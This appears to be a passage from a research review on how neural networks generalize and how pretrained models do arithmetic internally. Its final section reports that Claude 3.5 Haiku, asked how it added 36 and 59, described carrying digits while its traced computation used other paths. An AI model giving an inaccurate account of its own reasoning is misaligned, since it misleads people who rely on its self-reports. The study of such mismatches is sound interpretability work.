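The same preference would explain why networks trained on short parity problems fail on longer ones. In this notation, parity is the product of all the bits, and the number of −1s stands in for length. If three-bit training inputs contain at most one −1, the formula x₀ + x₁ + x₂ − 2 gives the correct parity for all of them. For inputs with two −1s, it gives −3 instead of 1. Abbe and colleagues proved that some formula of degree r or less always fits training inputs with at most r −1s.

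They also proved that three simplified kinds of network are biased toward low-degree solutions. In one of them, the first layer keeps its random weights and only the output weights are trained. The more bits a product contains, the more weakly the random units respond to it. Fitting a high-degree term therefore requires larger output weights, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest output weights. This explanation resembles the circuit-efficiency account of grokking, but here the bias toward small weights does not come from weight decay.

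For transformers, the evidence is experimental, and the results depend on the design. In the main experiments, each position could attend to every position. In some later ones, each position could attend only to itself and earlier positions, as in most language models, and the network had no positional encoding. When the target was x₀x₁ and x₀ was always 1 in training, the lowest-degree rule that fit the data was x₁, but this network learned 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁. The preference for low-degree rules largely held in six of the eight arrangements of the bits tested. MLPs also learned mixtures of the low-degree and high-degree formulas.

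### The shortest program

Zhou and colleagues compared this account with their own, in which a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its data. The intended rule in their test outputs 1 only if all 20 input bits are 1. Half the training inputs were all ones, and the rest had a single 0 somewhere in the first 15 bits, so the last five bits were always 1.

The last five bits never change in training, so the lowest-degree formula ignores them and would miss a 0 there. The shortest program checks for a 0 anywhere, because excluding the last five bits would make it longer. In the test, half the inputs were all ones and half had a single 0 among the last five bits. The lowest-degree formula would score 50%, but the transformer scored 100%. Zhou and colleagues note that the result does not hold for MLPs, which fits their view that simplicity depends on the architecture.

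Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case because every bit in the input matters. They trained transformers on the product of four bits, one of which was always 1 in training. When the input contained only those four bits, the network almost recovered the full product. When they added a few irrelevant bits, it mostly ignored the constant bit.

This reply may be right, but the AND test also differed in its model architecture. Zhou and colleagues used a transformer that attends only to earlier positions, which can weaken the preference for low degrees even when most of the bits are irrelevant.

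### From bits to whole numbers

The lowest-degree account is less reliable when inputs can take more than two values. In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) considered multiplying two whole numbers when at least one is always 1 in training. The lowest-degree formula that fits the training data is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives 6 for 3 × 4 instead of 12. In experiments with whole-number inputs, transformers learned the lowest-degree formula in some cases and higher-degree ones in others.

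The account can even fail when the intended rule is a constant. If the right answer is always 1, and the input x₁ is always 1 in training, the lowest-degree formula that fits is the constant 1. Pushkin and colleagues proved that one model with a random first layer instead approaches 0.4x₁ + 0.6, which equals 1 in training but 2.6 when x₁ is 5. The proof requires the other inputs to take at least three values each, so it doesn't contradict the results for bits.

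Models with a random first layer again prefer low degrees if the numbers are encoded as evenly spaced points on a circle. The values +1 and −1 are the two-point case. Which rule is simple for a network therefore depends partly on how its input numbers are encoded.

### Building in a different preference

In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried to counteract the preference with an attention mask that lowers the attention between positions that should not interact. Training can still adjust the mask. When transformers learned x₀x₁ from data that left out the case where both inputs are −1, ordinary ones got every unseen input wrong in all five runs, while those with the mask got every one right.

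Networks whose starting query and key weights produced the same attention pattern still scored 0% on unseen inputs, because training erased the pattern. Networks with a mask that had random starting values also scored 0%, so the extra parameters alone do not explain the improvement.

The mask also reduced the number of examples needed for arithmetic. With 4,000 training sums, it raised accuracy on other three-digit sums from 1.0% to 60.4%. But Ma and colleagues designed each mask from their knowledge of the task, such as which digits belong to the same column. They call this an oracle assumption, and it means the networks did not learn that part of the rule from the examples.

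### Why parity is hard

Parity has a simple program in the original RASP language, so program length alone does not explain why transformers struggle with it. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting what RASP-L programs can do. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) offer an explanation that does not depend on the choice of programming language.

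They use average sensitivity, which for a yes-or-no function is the average number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. For inputs of 101 bits:

| Function | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| First bit | 1 |
| Majority | about 8 |
| Parity | 101 |

Attention averages over positions, so flipping one bit in a long input usually changes the average only slightly. Parity reverses whenever a single bit flips, so a transformer that computes it needs large weights or a layer normalisation step that greatly magnifies small differences. Small changes to the weights can disrupt this magnification. Hahn and Rofin proved that, for long enough inputs, even tiny random changes to the weights of such a transformer will substantially change its answers. A network with almost the right weights will therefore fail on long enough inputs.

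Transformers trained to compute parity on inputs of 4 to 30 bits became more fragile as the inputs got longer. Those trained to compute the majority or return the first bit were orders of magnitude less fragile, and their fragility hardly increased with length. When transformers computed parity with a scratchpad that recorded the parity so far after each bit, each step had low sensitivity, and fragility stayed low even at lengths of about 300.

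The theory also makes a prediction about functions with no obvious rule. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on part of the tables of random 10-bit functions and had them fill in the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, and new networks trained on the completed tables were less fragile than networks trained on the originals.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) identifies other tasks whose sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, including multiplication and finding a median. This may be one reason multiplication is so much harder for transformers than addition.

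A function's average sensitivity is the sum, over its terms, of the squared coefficient times the number of bits in the term, so sensitivity is related to degree. But low sensitivity cannot explain every preference for a low degree. x₀x₁ has degree 2 and x₀ + x₁ − 1 has degree 1, yet both have an average sensitivity of 2, because the two single-bit terms in the second function contribute 1 each. Hahn and Rofin's theorem also applies to very long inputs and describes which solutions are fragile, not which ones training will reach.

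### Shortcuts through a sequence of steps

Parity is an example of state tracking, which means following something that changes step by step. A finite automaton does this with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them after each symbol. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) classifies such problems by how the state can change. An instruction such as "turn the switch on" has the same result whatever came before, while the result of "flip the switch" depends on the current state. Problems that need only the first kind of instruction form an easier class, which excludes parity.

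*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) showed that a shallow transformer can use parallel computation to simulate an automaton with far fewer layers than the automaton takes steps. For some automata, the number of layers does not depend on the length of the input. Transformers also learned such shortcuts in training.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined which shortcuts language models learn for tracking objects through a series of rearrangements. They considered four possible procedures and found evidence for two.

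Under one rule, the model combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and repeats this until one result remains. With four rearrangements, it computes a₀a₁ and a₂a₃, then combines those two results. With 1,024 rearrangements, this takes ten rounds instead of the 1,023 steps needed to combine them one at a time.

In the other procedure, the model first works out whether the whole series amounts to an odd or even number of swaps. For five objects, this rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders. The model then uses pairwise combination to find the right order among the rest. This second stage seems hard to learn reliably, and models that use this procedure sometimes do much worse on long sequences.

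The procedure a model learned varied greatly from run to run. Li and colleagues could steer the choice by first training the model on a task that encouraged or discouraged the use of parity (whether a number is odd or even). Parity can be a plausible shortcut for a transformer, since Hahn and Rofin's networks could also learn it at short, fixed lengths, although learning it becomes severely difficult as inputs grow.

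### The effect of the training data

Sometimes a network learns a narrow rule because the training data contain few examples of anything else. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2021) compared two ways of choosing numbers for addition problems of up to 60 digits. If every number is equally likely, 90% have 60 digits and about one in 100,000 has 55 or fewer. A model trained on such numbers scored 100% on new problems of the same kind but 1.4% when all lengths were equally common, which is roughly what a model that can add only 60-digit numbers would score. A model trained on an equal mix of lengths scored 100% on both tests.

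A network's out-of-distribution score can also overstate what it has learned if the test data contain the same statistical bias as the training data. For example, if a program generates lists in which the smallest number usually comes first, a network that just copies the first number will do well at finding the minimum, even on lists much longer than those in training. Kirk (2026), in *Statistical Bias Leads to Overestimated OOD Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, added statistical biases to several toy tasks and found that transformers relied heavily on them.

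Even examples that do not directly show the rule can affect which rule a network learns. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to turn English statements into questions. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?", but only the correct rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

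Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The networks also had to copy some statements unchanged, and the researchers varied the share of these that had a clause in the middle, like the one about the unicorn that doesn't sing. When this share reached 10%, average accuracy on questions where the two rules give different answers jumped from near zero to about 80%. But individual runs were split, with some near 0% and others between 80% and 100%. Some runs still learned the wrong rule when all the copied statements had a clause in the middle.

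### The effect of the seed

Zhao, Qin and colleagues also measured how often networks extend counting and addition to longer inputs. They trained 250 counting networks of each size on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. They trained 200 addition networks of each size on numbers of up to 35 digits, using reversed answers and index hints, and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

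At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that did well on longer inputs and one that did badly. The two groups remained when the researchers measured the largest loss on any token instead of exact match, so the split was not just an effect of the scoring method.

A network also needs a minimum number of layers before any seed succeeds. One-layer networks trained to count were nearly perfect at the training lengths, but all of them failed on longer sequences, however wide they were. In the addition experiments that varied depth, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers.

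Above the minimum size, a small change in the chance of success can look like a sudden new ability. When the share of successful runs rises from 45% to 55%, the median run goes from failing to succeeding. Zhou and colleagues reported medians for counting, so a substantial minority of their runs could have failed. In one range of sizes, making the counting networks wider lowered average accuracy because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

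*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* trained 15 addition models, one for each combination of three sets of starting weights and five data orders, and attributed the large differences between runs to both factors. In the sorting experiments, a small change in the initial scale of one layer determined which solution every network found.

### Which notion of simplicity works best?

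Each notion of simplicity has made correct predictions, but none works across all the toy tasks.

| Notion of simplicity | What it has predicted | Where it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest degree | Answers on unseen combinations of bits; parity's failure on longer inputs | The 20-bit AND test; some tasks with whole numbers |
| Shortest RASP-L program | The AND test; which of seven tasks extend to longer inputs | Sorting and counting networks that fail on longer inputs although a short program exists |
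| Low sensitivity | Parity's difficulty; the benefit of a scratchpad; how transformers complete random functions | The choice between x₀x₁ and x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
| Smallest weights for the same output | Loss of a general rule after further training on too little data | Does not by itself explain grokking without weight decay |

Transformers can also fail on tasks with low sensitivity. In copying a string of two repeating symbols, each output depends on a single input symbol, yet transformers fail on longer strings. Program length predicts this failure better than sensitivity does.

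The shortest-program account is the most useful of the four for length generalization. All four rank rules by simplicity, but none predicts how often training will find the simplest one. Networks with the same architecture and data can learn different rules, so simplicity can at most make one rule more likely than another.

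## What evidence can show that a network follows one rule and not another?

No measure of simplicity reliably predicts which rule a network will learn, so researchers have to examine the trained network. Finding out which function it computes requires different evidence from finding out which procedure it uses. The table lists the main kinds of evidence for each, roughly from weakest to strongest.

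| Question | Evidence | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Accuracy on a random held-out split | Memorising the training examples | Look-alike rules that agree with the intended rule on similar data |
| Function | Longer, larger or otherwise shifted inputs | Rules that fail on that shift | Rules that fail further out or on rare cases |
| Function | Inputs built to break a suspected rule | That rule | Rules nobody has suspected |
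| Function | A check of every input | Every other function | The procedure |
| Procedure | Probes | The absence of the information | Whether the network uses it |
| Procedure | Ablations | The irrelevance of a component | What the component does |
| Procedure | Copying internal values between inputs | Procedures that predict a different effect | Procedures that predict the same effect |
| Both | Short proofs based on an explanation | Accuracy below the proved bound | Other explanations that support an equally good proof |

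The order is only rough, because a test excludes only rules that would have given a different result. The single sum 289 + 173 rules out the carry-flag rule in Shintani's networks, which held-out sums below 100 can't do, however many are tested. Checking every input, as is possible for addition modulo 113, shows which function a network computes, but not whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

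### Thousands of explanations for one network

Several explanations of a network's procedure can pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such explanations in a network small enough to search completely. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, and it computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. Simpler logic gates can produce XOR in many ways. For example, "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a" always give the same output but use different intermediate results.

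The researchers first worked from the network to an algorithm. They ran every possible circuit with all other units and connections removed, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates. An average of 535.8 readings per circuit fitted the activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of units in the network that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. They tested each mapping by swapping internal values, much as in the Alpaca study, and found 159 with perfect scores, some for each algorithm.

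No network had exactly one circuit reading, and larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs. A unit that acts as a logic gate can therefore follow only 16 patterns, and many units will fit some gate by coincidence. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained networks to compute several gates at once, up to about four. They also count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, so there are fewer different procedures than explanations. But even in a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

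### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that swapping internal values is a weak test if researchers can choose any mapping between the network and the algorithm. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task, that no two inputs produce the same internal state, and that each possible output has an internal state that produces it.

Under these assumptions, the mapping carries out the algorithm, and the network only supplies information about the input. The internal state identifies the input, so the mapping can look up whatever value the algorithm would have computed from it. When a researcher swaps in another value, the mapping converts it into a state that produces the output the algorithm would give.

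In one experiment with sentences such as "Ana and Tom met, and Tom gave a mango to", a language model with 410 million parameters began to choose the right name only after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly from the start of training. The score of a linear mapping followed the model's performance much more closely and came near perfect only at the end of training.

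Changing the test data also showed that the flexible mapping had not found a real intermediate result. It scored low when the researchers trained it on one set of names and tested it on another, but a mapping that had found a real intermediate result should have worked on the new names too.

### Neuron groups in language models

The same problem affects pretrained language models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons (MLP units) from Qwen3-32B, which changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, then asked how much of such a group is necessary. The November study used groups of 12 neurons in smaller models, which made it possible to test all 4,096 subsets of each group.

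Yavuz asked a model who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, and replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from a run on a simpler question, who the main character is. The model then preferred "Simba", the intermediate answer, to "Scar", the correct one. Across three models and a set of similar questions, copying selected neurons caused this switch in 28 of 32 cases, while copying random neurons never did. The full group was rarely necessary, and the smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons.

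In 17 of the 28 cases, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could change the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, although Yavuz chose the cutoff between higher and lower confidence after seeing some of the results.

In another experiment, on capital cities, the usual evidence was misleading. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero made almost no difference. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from questions about other capitals also made almost no difference. These activations were nearly constant across questions, so setting them to zero had removed a steady signal that the model relied on, and there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city. Yavuz therefore recommends replacing a group's activations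 with their values from other inputs, as well as comparing the group with random neurons. The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model in the main experiment and no model above two billion parameters.

### Can several explanations be true?

One response is to make the tests stricter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found that a dead salmon responded to photographs of people. Interpretability methods can similarly find explanations in networks with random weights. For example, a probe on a randomly initialised language model could predict to some extent whether a film review was positive. The paper recommends also running every method on randomised networks and testing whether the trained network gives a clearly different result.

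Comparison with a random network is an easy test to pass, and passing it does not single out one explanation. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state the assumptions under which their tests would single one out. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on these assumptions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests further criteria, such as whether a feature stays the same across different kinds of data. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of a network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit is enough, since one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a different explanation.

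Allowing only linear mappings also helps, but Sutter and colleagues could not give a formal reason to assume networks store information linearly. Some linear mappings scored higher than the network's accuracy, which suggests they too had learned part of the task.

Several explanations can also be true at once. If a network contains two circuits that can each produce the answer, removing either one may change nothing. Yavuz's separate subsets may be an example. Two researchers who each report a sufficient circuit do not contradict each other unless one claims to have found the only mechanism.

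Méloux and colleagues mention a more radical possibility, that incompatible explanations may coexist as they do in physics. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help people predict and control the network. This is reasonable when the rival explanations agree on every possible input, but less reassuring when the network will meet new kinds of input, where explanations that agree on every test so far may predict different answers.

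### Compact proofs

Another approach requires an explanation to support a proof about the network's accuracy. Running the network on every input proves its accuracy, but uses no understanding of the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

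The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy whatever receives the most attention. The researchers used this account to write programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. These are three of their 102 strategies:

| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
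| Nothing; it runs all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.31% |
| The full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof reduces every list to simpler ones. For 3, 5, 9, 7, it checks lists that contain only 9, 7 and 3, or only 9, 7 and 5. Because attention produces a weighted average, a network that gets all the relevant simpler lists right must also get the original right.

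The shortest proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation is not exact. For every part of the network it does not cover, the researchers have to assume the most harmful values, which is a worst-case form of ablation. Small errors in several parts can then add up to a bound far larger than the real error, even when they mostly cancel in practice. A poor bound therefore does not prove an explanation wrong. Gross and colleagues regard this accumulation of errors as a major obstacle to short proofs.

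Good bounds are informative, however, and they helped with the dispute over how networks combine permutations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) could not get a useful bound from either earlier account, one based on multiplying matrices and the other on cosets. They then found a structure that both had missed, in which the network learns a small set of vectors and the matrices rearrange these vectors among themselves. For permutations of five objects, the set can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which the matrices shuffle just as the permutations shuffle the objects.

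Proofs based on this structure ran three times as fast as checking every input. They guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the rest, the explanation may be incomplete or the bounds may be too loose.

### The MLP as numerical integration

Compact proofs also led researchers to look more closely at the MLP in modular addition. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied transformers with constant attention, the kind in which Zhong and colleagues had found the Pizza. If x, y and z are the angles of a, b and a candidate answer c, then

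∫ ReLU(cos((x + y)/2 + φ)) × cos(z + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(x + y − z)

where φ runs around the full circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the right answer. Each MLP unit has its own shift φ and contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under this curve. As in He, Wang and colleagues' later account of units voting, this works because the shifts are spread evenly around the circle.

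In the main network, the approximation was off by 3–5%, depending on the frequency. The proof, which did not require running the network on every pair of numbers, guaranteed errors below 48–70%. The bound is loose, but we would have no reason to expect an MLP to satisfy it if its units did not approximate the integral.

Yip and colleagues also found that the outputs alone suggested the wrong procedure. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits and the Pizza formula only 86%, although this network cannot use attention to multiply as the Clock requires. This happens because most units also respond weakly to twice their main frequency. The second signal strengthens the right answer when the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza works badly, and so makes the combined logits look more like the Clock's. When the researchers isolated the part of ReLU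 that carries out the Pizza, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 85%.

### A guarantee for every length

All these proofs apply to inputs of a fixed size. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) obtained a guarantee for numbers of any length by limiting what the network can read. The system combines Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that processes text and images, with a conventional program called the runtime. The runtime lays out a problem on a grid and shows the model three cells at a time. The model outputs a result for those cells and, if needed, the next operation. The runtime then writes the result on the grid and moves to the next cells. The model keeps no memory between steps.

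Here is how the system adds 289 and 173, a sum that defeats the carry-flag rule:

| Carry | Top digit | Bottom digit | Model's output | Result on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank | 9 | 3 | 12 | 2, carry 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 16 | 6, carry 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| blank | blank | blank | stop | 462 |

Addition has 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible views, because the carry cell is blank or 1 and each of the two digit cells is blank or holds one of ten digits. A sum of 1,000 digits uses the same 242 views. With multiplication, subtraction and the steps needed for division, the total is 2,446.

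Mohsenvand's first theorem states that a model that is correct on every view that can occur is correct on inputs of every length. If the grid is correct so far, the model receives one of these views and gives the correct output, so the grid is still correct after the next step. Checking all 2,446 views took 3.5 minutes on a laptop, and the model was correct on every one. Testing long sums would have been less complete, since nine sums of 4 to 1,024 digits used only 202 of the 242 addition views.

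The second theorem covers models that can also read their earlier steps, as in chain of thought. For these, no finite set of tests can guarantee correct answers at every length. Mohsenvand proved this by constructing networks that contain a correct look-up table and one harmful attention head. The table gives the right answer a lead of R in the logits. The head raises the wrong answer's logit by

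4Rk / (e^c + n)

where n is the number of tokens in the context, k is how many of them are inputs to the procedure, and c is the head's attention score for a fixed token at the start. If half the tokens are inputs, the wrong answer wins once n exceeds e^c. With e^c = 1,000, for instance, the head adds only 0.18R at 100 tokens but 1.5R at 3,000. For any set of tests, a large enough c moves the first error beyond the longest test.

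Such a network resembles Kripke's quus, since it follows the rule on every case anyone has tried and departs from it on later ones. The theorem does not imply that real language models contain such a head. It also applies only to tests of a model's answers, so a researcher might still be able to rule out the head by examining the weights.

The guarantee also has to hold despite rounding differences, which can make the same model produce slightly different logits on different hardware. The right output led by at least 3.02 on every view, so it stays first as long as each logit changes by less than 1.51. Compressing the weights to four bits caused a much larger change in an earlier version of the system, turning one lead of 9.4 into a deficit of 8.9. The check therefore has to be run on the device that will run the model.

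Much of the arithmetic procedure lies outside the model. The runtime chooses the layout, decides which cells come next and controls the outer loops of division and square roots. Mohsenvand proved the theorems in the proof-checking language Lean, but the proofs assume that the runtime shows only listed views and that its procedures are correct. The runtime checks the first assumption at every step, and the second relies on the standard pencil-and-paper methods.

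The model's part of the computation is a finite table, and training covered all of it. Before training, the model passed only 12 of the 2,446 views. The guarantee therefore shows that the model and the runtime together can add numbers of any length, but not that the model learned to extend addition from short examples. The guarantee also does not cover turning a question into a calculation. A version of the model trained to do this in conversation got that step wrong on about 7% of new word problems.

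## How do pretrained language models do arithmetic internally?

A pretrained language model learns to predict ordinary text and picks up arithmetic from the sums in that text, whereas a toy network trains on one task. Given "36+59=", a pretrained model can answer 95 without writing any steps. Many models treat each whole number up to some limit as a single token. The limit is 361 in GPT-J, a 2021 model with six billion parameters, and 999 in Llama 3. When the answer is a single token, the model has to produce it in one pass through its layers.

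### Size and remainder

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* found that different parts of a model estimated the size of the answer and worked out its remainders. The researchers further trained GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It answered 99.74% of held-out questions correctly. To see what the model would have answered after each layer, they applied its output weights to its internal values at that point, a technique called the logit lens. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

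The researchers also wrote each layer's effect on the logits as a sum of waves over the numbers from 0 to 520. For 15 + 93, a wave with a period of 2 raises the logits of all even numbers, and one with a period of 10 raises those of 98, 108, 118 and so on. A wave with a period of 520 raises the logits of a broad range of numbers around 108. Adding up the five largest waves was enough to pick out 108.

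To find out what each kind of wave does, they removed either the long waves (periods above about 10) or the short ones from the outputs of different layers:

| Layers changed | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Removing the low-frequency components from the MLPs' outputs caused the model to make errors of 10, 50 or 100, but it still got the last digit right. Removing the high-frequency components from attention's outputs caused errors smaller than 6. The MLPs therefore mainly compute the answer's approximate size, while attention contributes more to computing remainders, such as the last digit, which is the remainder after division by 10.

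Pretraining matters for this procedure. The same network trained on the sums from random weights reached 94.44% accuracy, showed no strong short waves and was often off by one. A smaller model, GPT-2-small, reached only 53.95% from random weights. With pretrained number embeddings and all other weights random, it reached 100% with all five seeds. The embeddings already place numbers on circles, so the network only has to learn how to use them.

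The evidence from larger models is weaker. 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10, as were all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. A wrong size estimate combined with a correct last digit would produce this pattern, but so would forgetting to carry, so the errors alone don't identify the procedure.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without further training: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They used all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Besides circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, these models have a circle with a period of 100 and a straight line along which numbers increase, so they also keep track of size. A point that moves along a line while going round a circle traces a helix, the shape of a spring. The full description of a number a has nine parts:

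a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J adds using a helix fitted to its internal states for numbers. The test gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal state for that number with the fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for copying the complete internal state and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the other 20%, but one fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not. The helix explains other tasks less well. For multiplying by 1.5, it did worse than a general-purpose summary of the same size.

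Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the end of the prompt.
2. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for a + b.
3. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits.

They call this the Clock, after the procedure in toy networks. But they inferred the second step from the inputs and outputs of those MLPs, and could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines. The Clock and the Pizza differ in this step, so the results support addition on circles without showing which version GPT-J uses. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for a + b accounted for less of the behaviour, and they suspect that this model also uses other methods.

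Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that representing numbers on circles protects against imprecision, though adding lengths along a straight line alone would seem simpler. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations. The fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.997), but adding numbers along the line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. A small error confuses 57 with 58 on a line because they are close together, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with a period of 2.

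When GPT-J adds incorrectly, it is often off by exactly 10. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. If the model were forgetting to carry, answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but they were not significantly more common. The model's logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the answers 10 above and 10 below the correct one are its strongest competitors.

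### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion by looking at individual neurons. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads move the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons per MLP layer, or 1.5%, are enough to produce it.

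Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to only one operand, for example when the first number is even, and often pass information to later layers instead of raising the logits of particular answers. Each neuron raises the correct answer's logit only slightly, and the model outputs 158 because many neurons raise its logit at once. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91% of the important neurons into types such as these, counting a neuron as a match if its strongest responses overlapped enough with the pattern.

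Two ablations tested the account. The first removed all neurons of one type. On problems that fit the type's pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and on other problems it fell less. The second removed, for each problem, neurons of several types that should apply to it. This did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons from types that should not apply.

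Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training. The final set of heuristics built up gradually, and removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage they examined. They saw no sign of the switch between mechanisms that happens in grokking. But the earliest checkpoint they examined could already do arithmetic well, so a switch could have happened before it.

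### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, computes a sum. Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the model's MLPs with a component that imitates them and is easier to interpret. The researchers can then draw a graph showing which features, or recognisable patterns of activity, contribute to an answer.

For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths:

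| Path | Input it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92 is 95, so the model answers 95. It does not need a separate step to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15, because the rough path already accounts for the size of both numbers. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. An estimate of 89 would have been nearer to 85, making the answer wrong by exactly 10, the most common kind of error in GPT-J. Choosing the nearest candidate is a simplification, since the model adds up the support that each path gives to every possible answer.

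The last-digit path depends on memorised facts, but the model also uses them outside explicit sums. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 to 39 minutes. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to predict the year 1995. Replacing it there with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the predicted year to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the same addition fact in sums and in references.

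### The model's account of its method

The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced its answer in that conversation and found the same features as before, not the schoolbook method.

The model's explanation of addition can differ from its computation because nothing in its training requires the two to match. It learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, usually by describing carrying, and it learned to add because adding correctly improved its predictions.

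A graph built from an imitation of the MLPs can miss part of what the model does, so it does not completely rule out a hidden carrying step. But it does show that the explanation left out the two paths that contributed to the answer.

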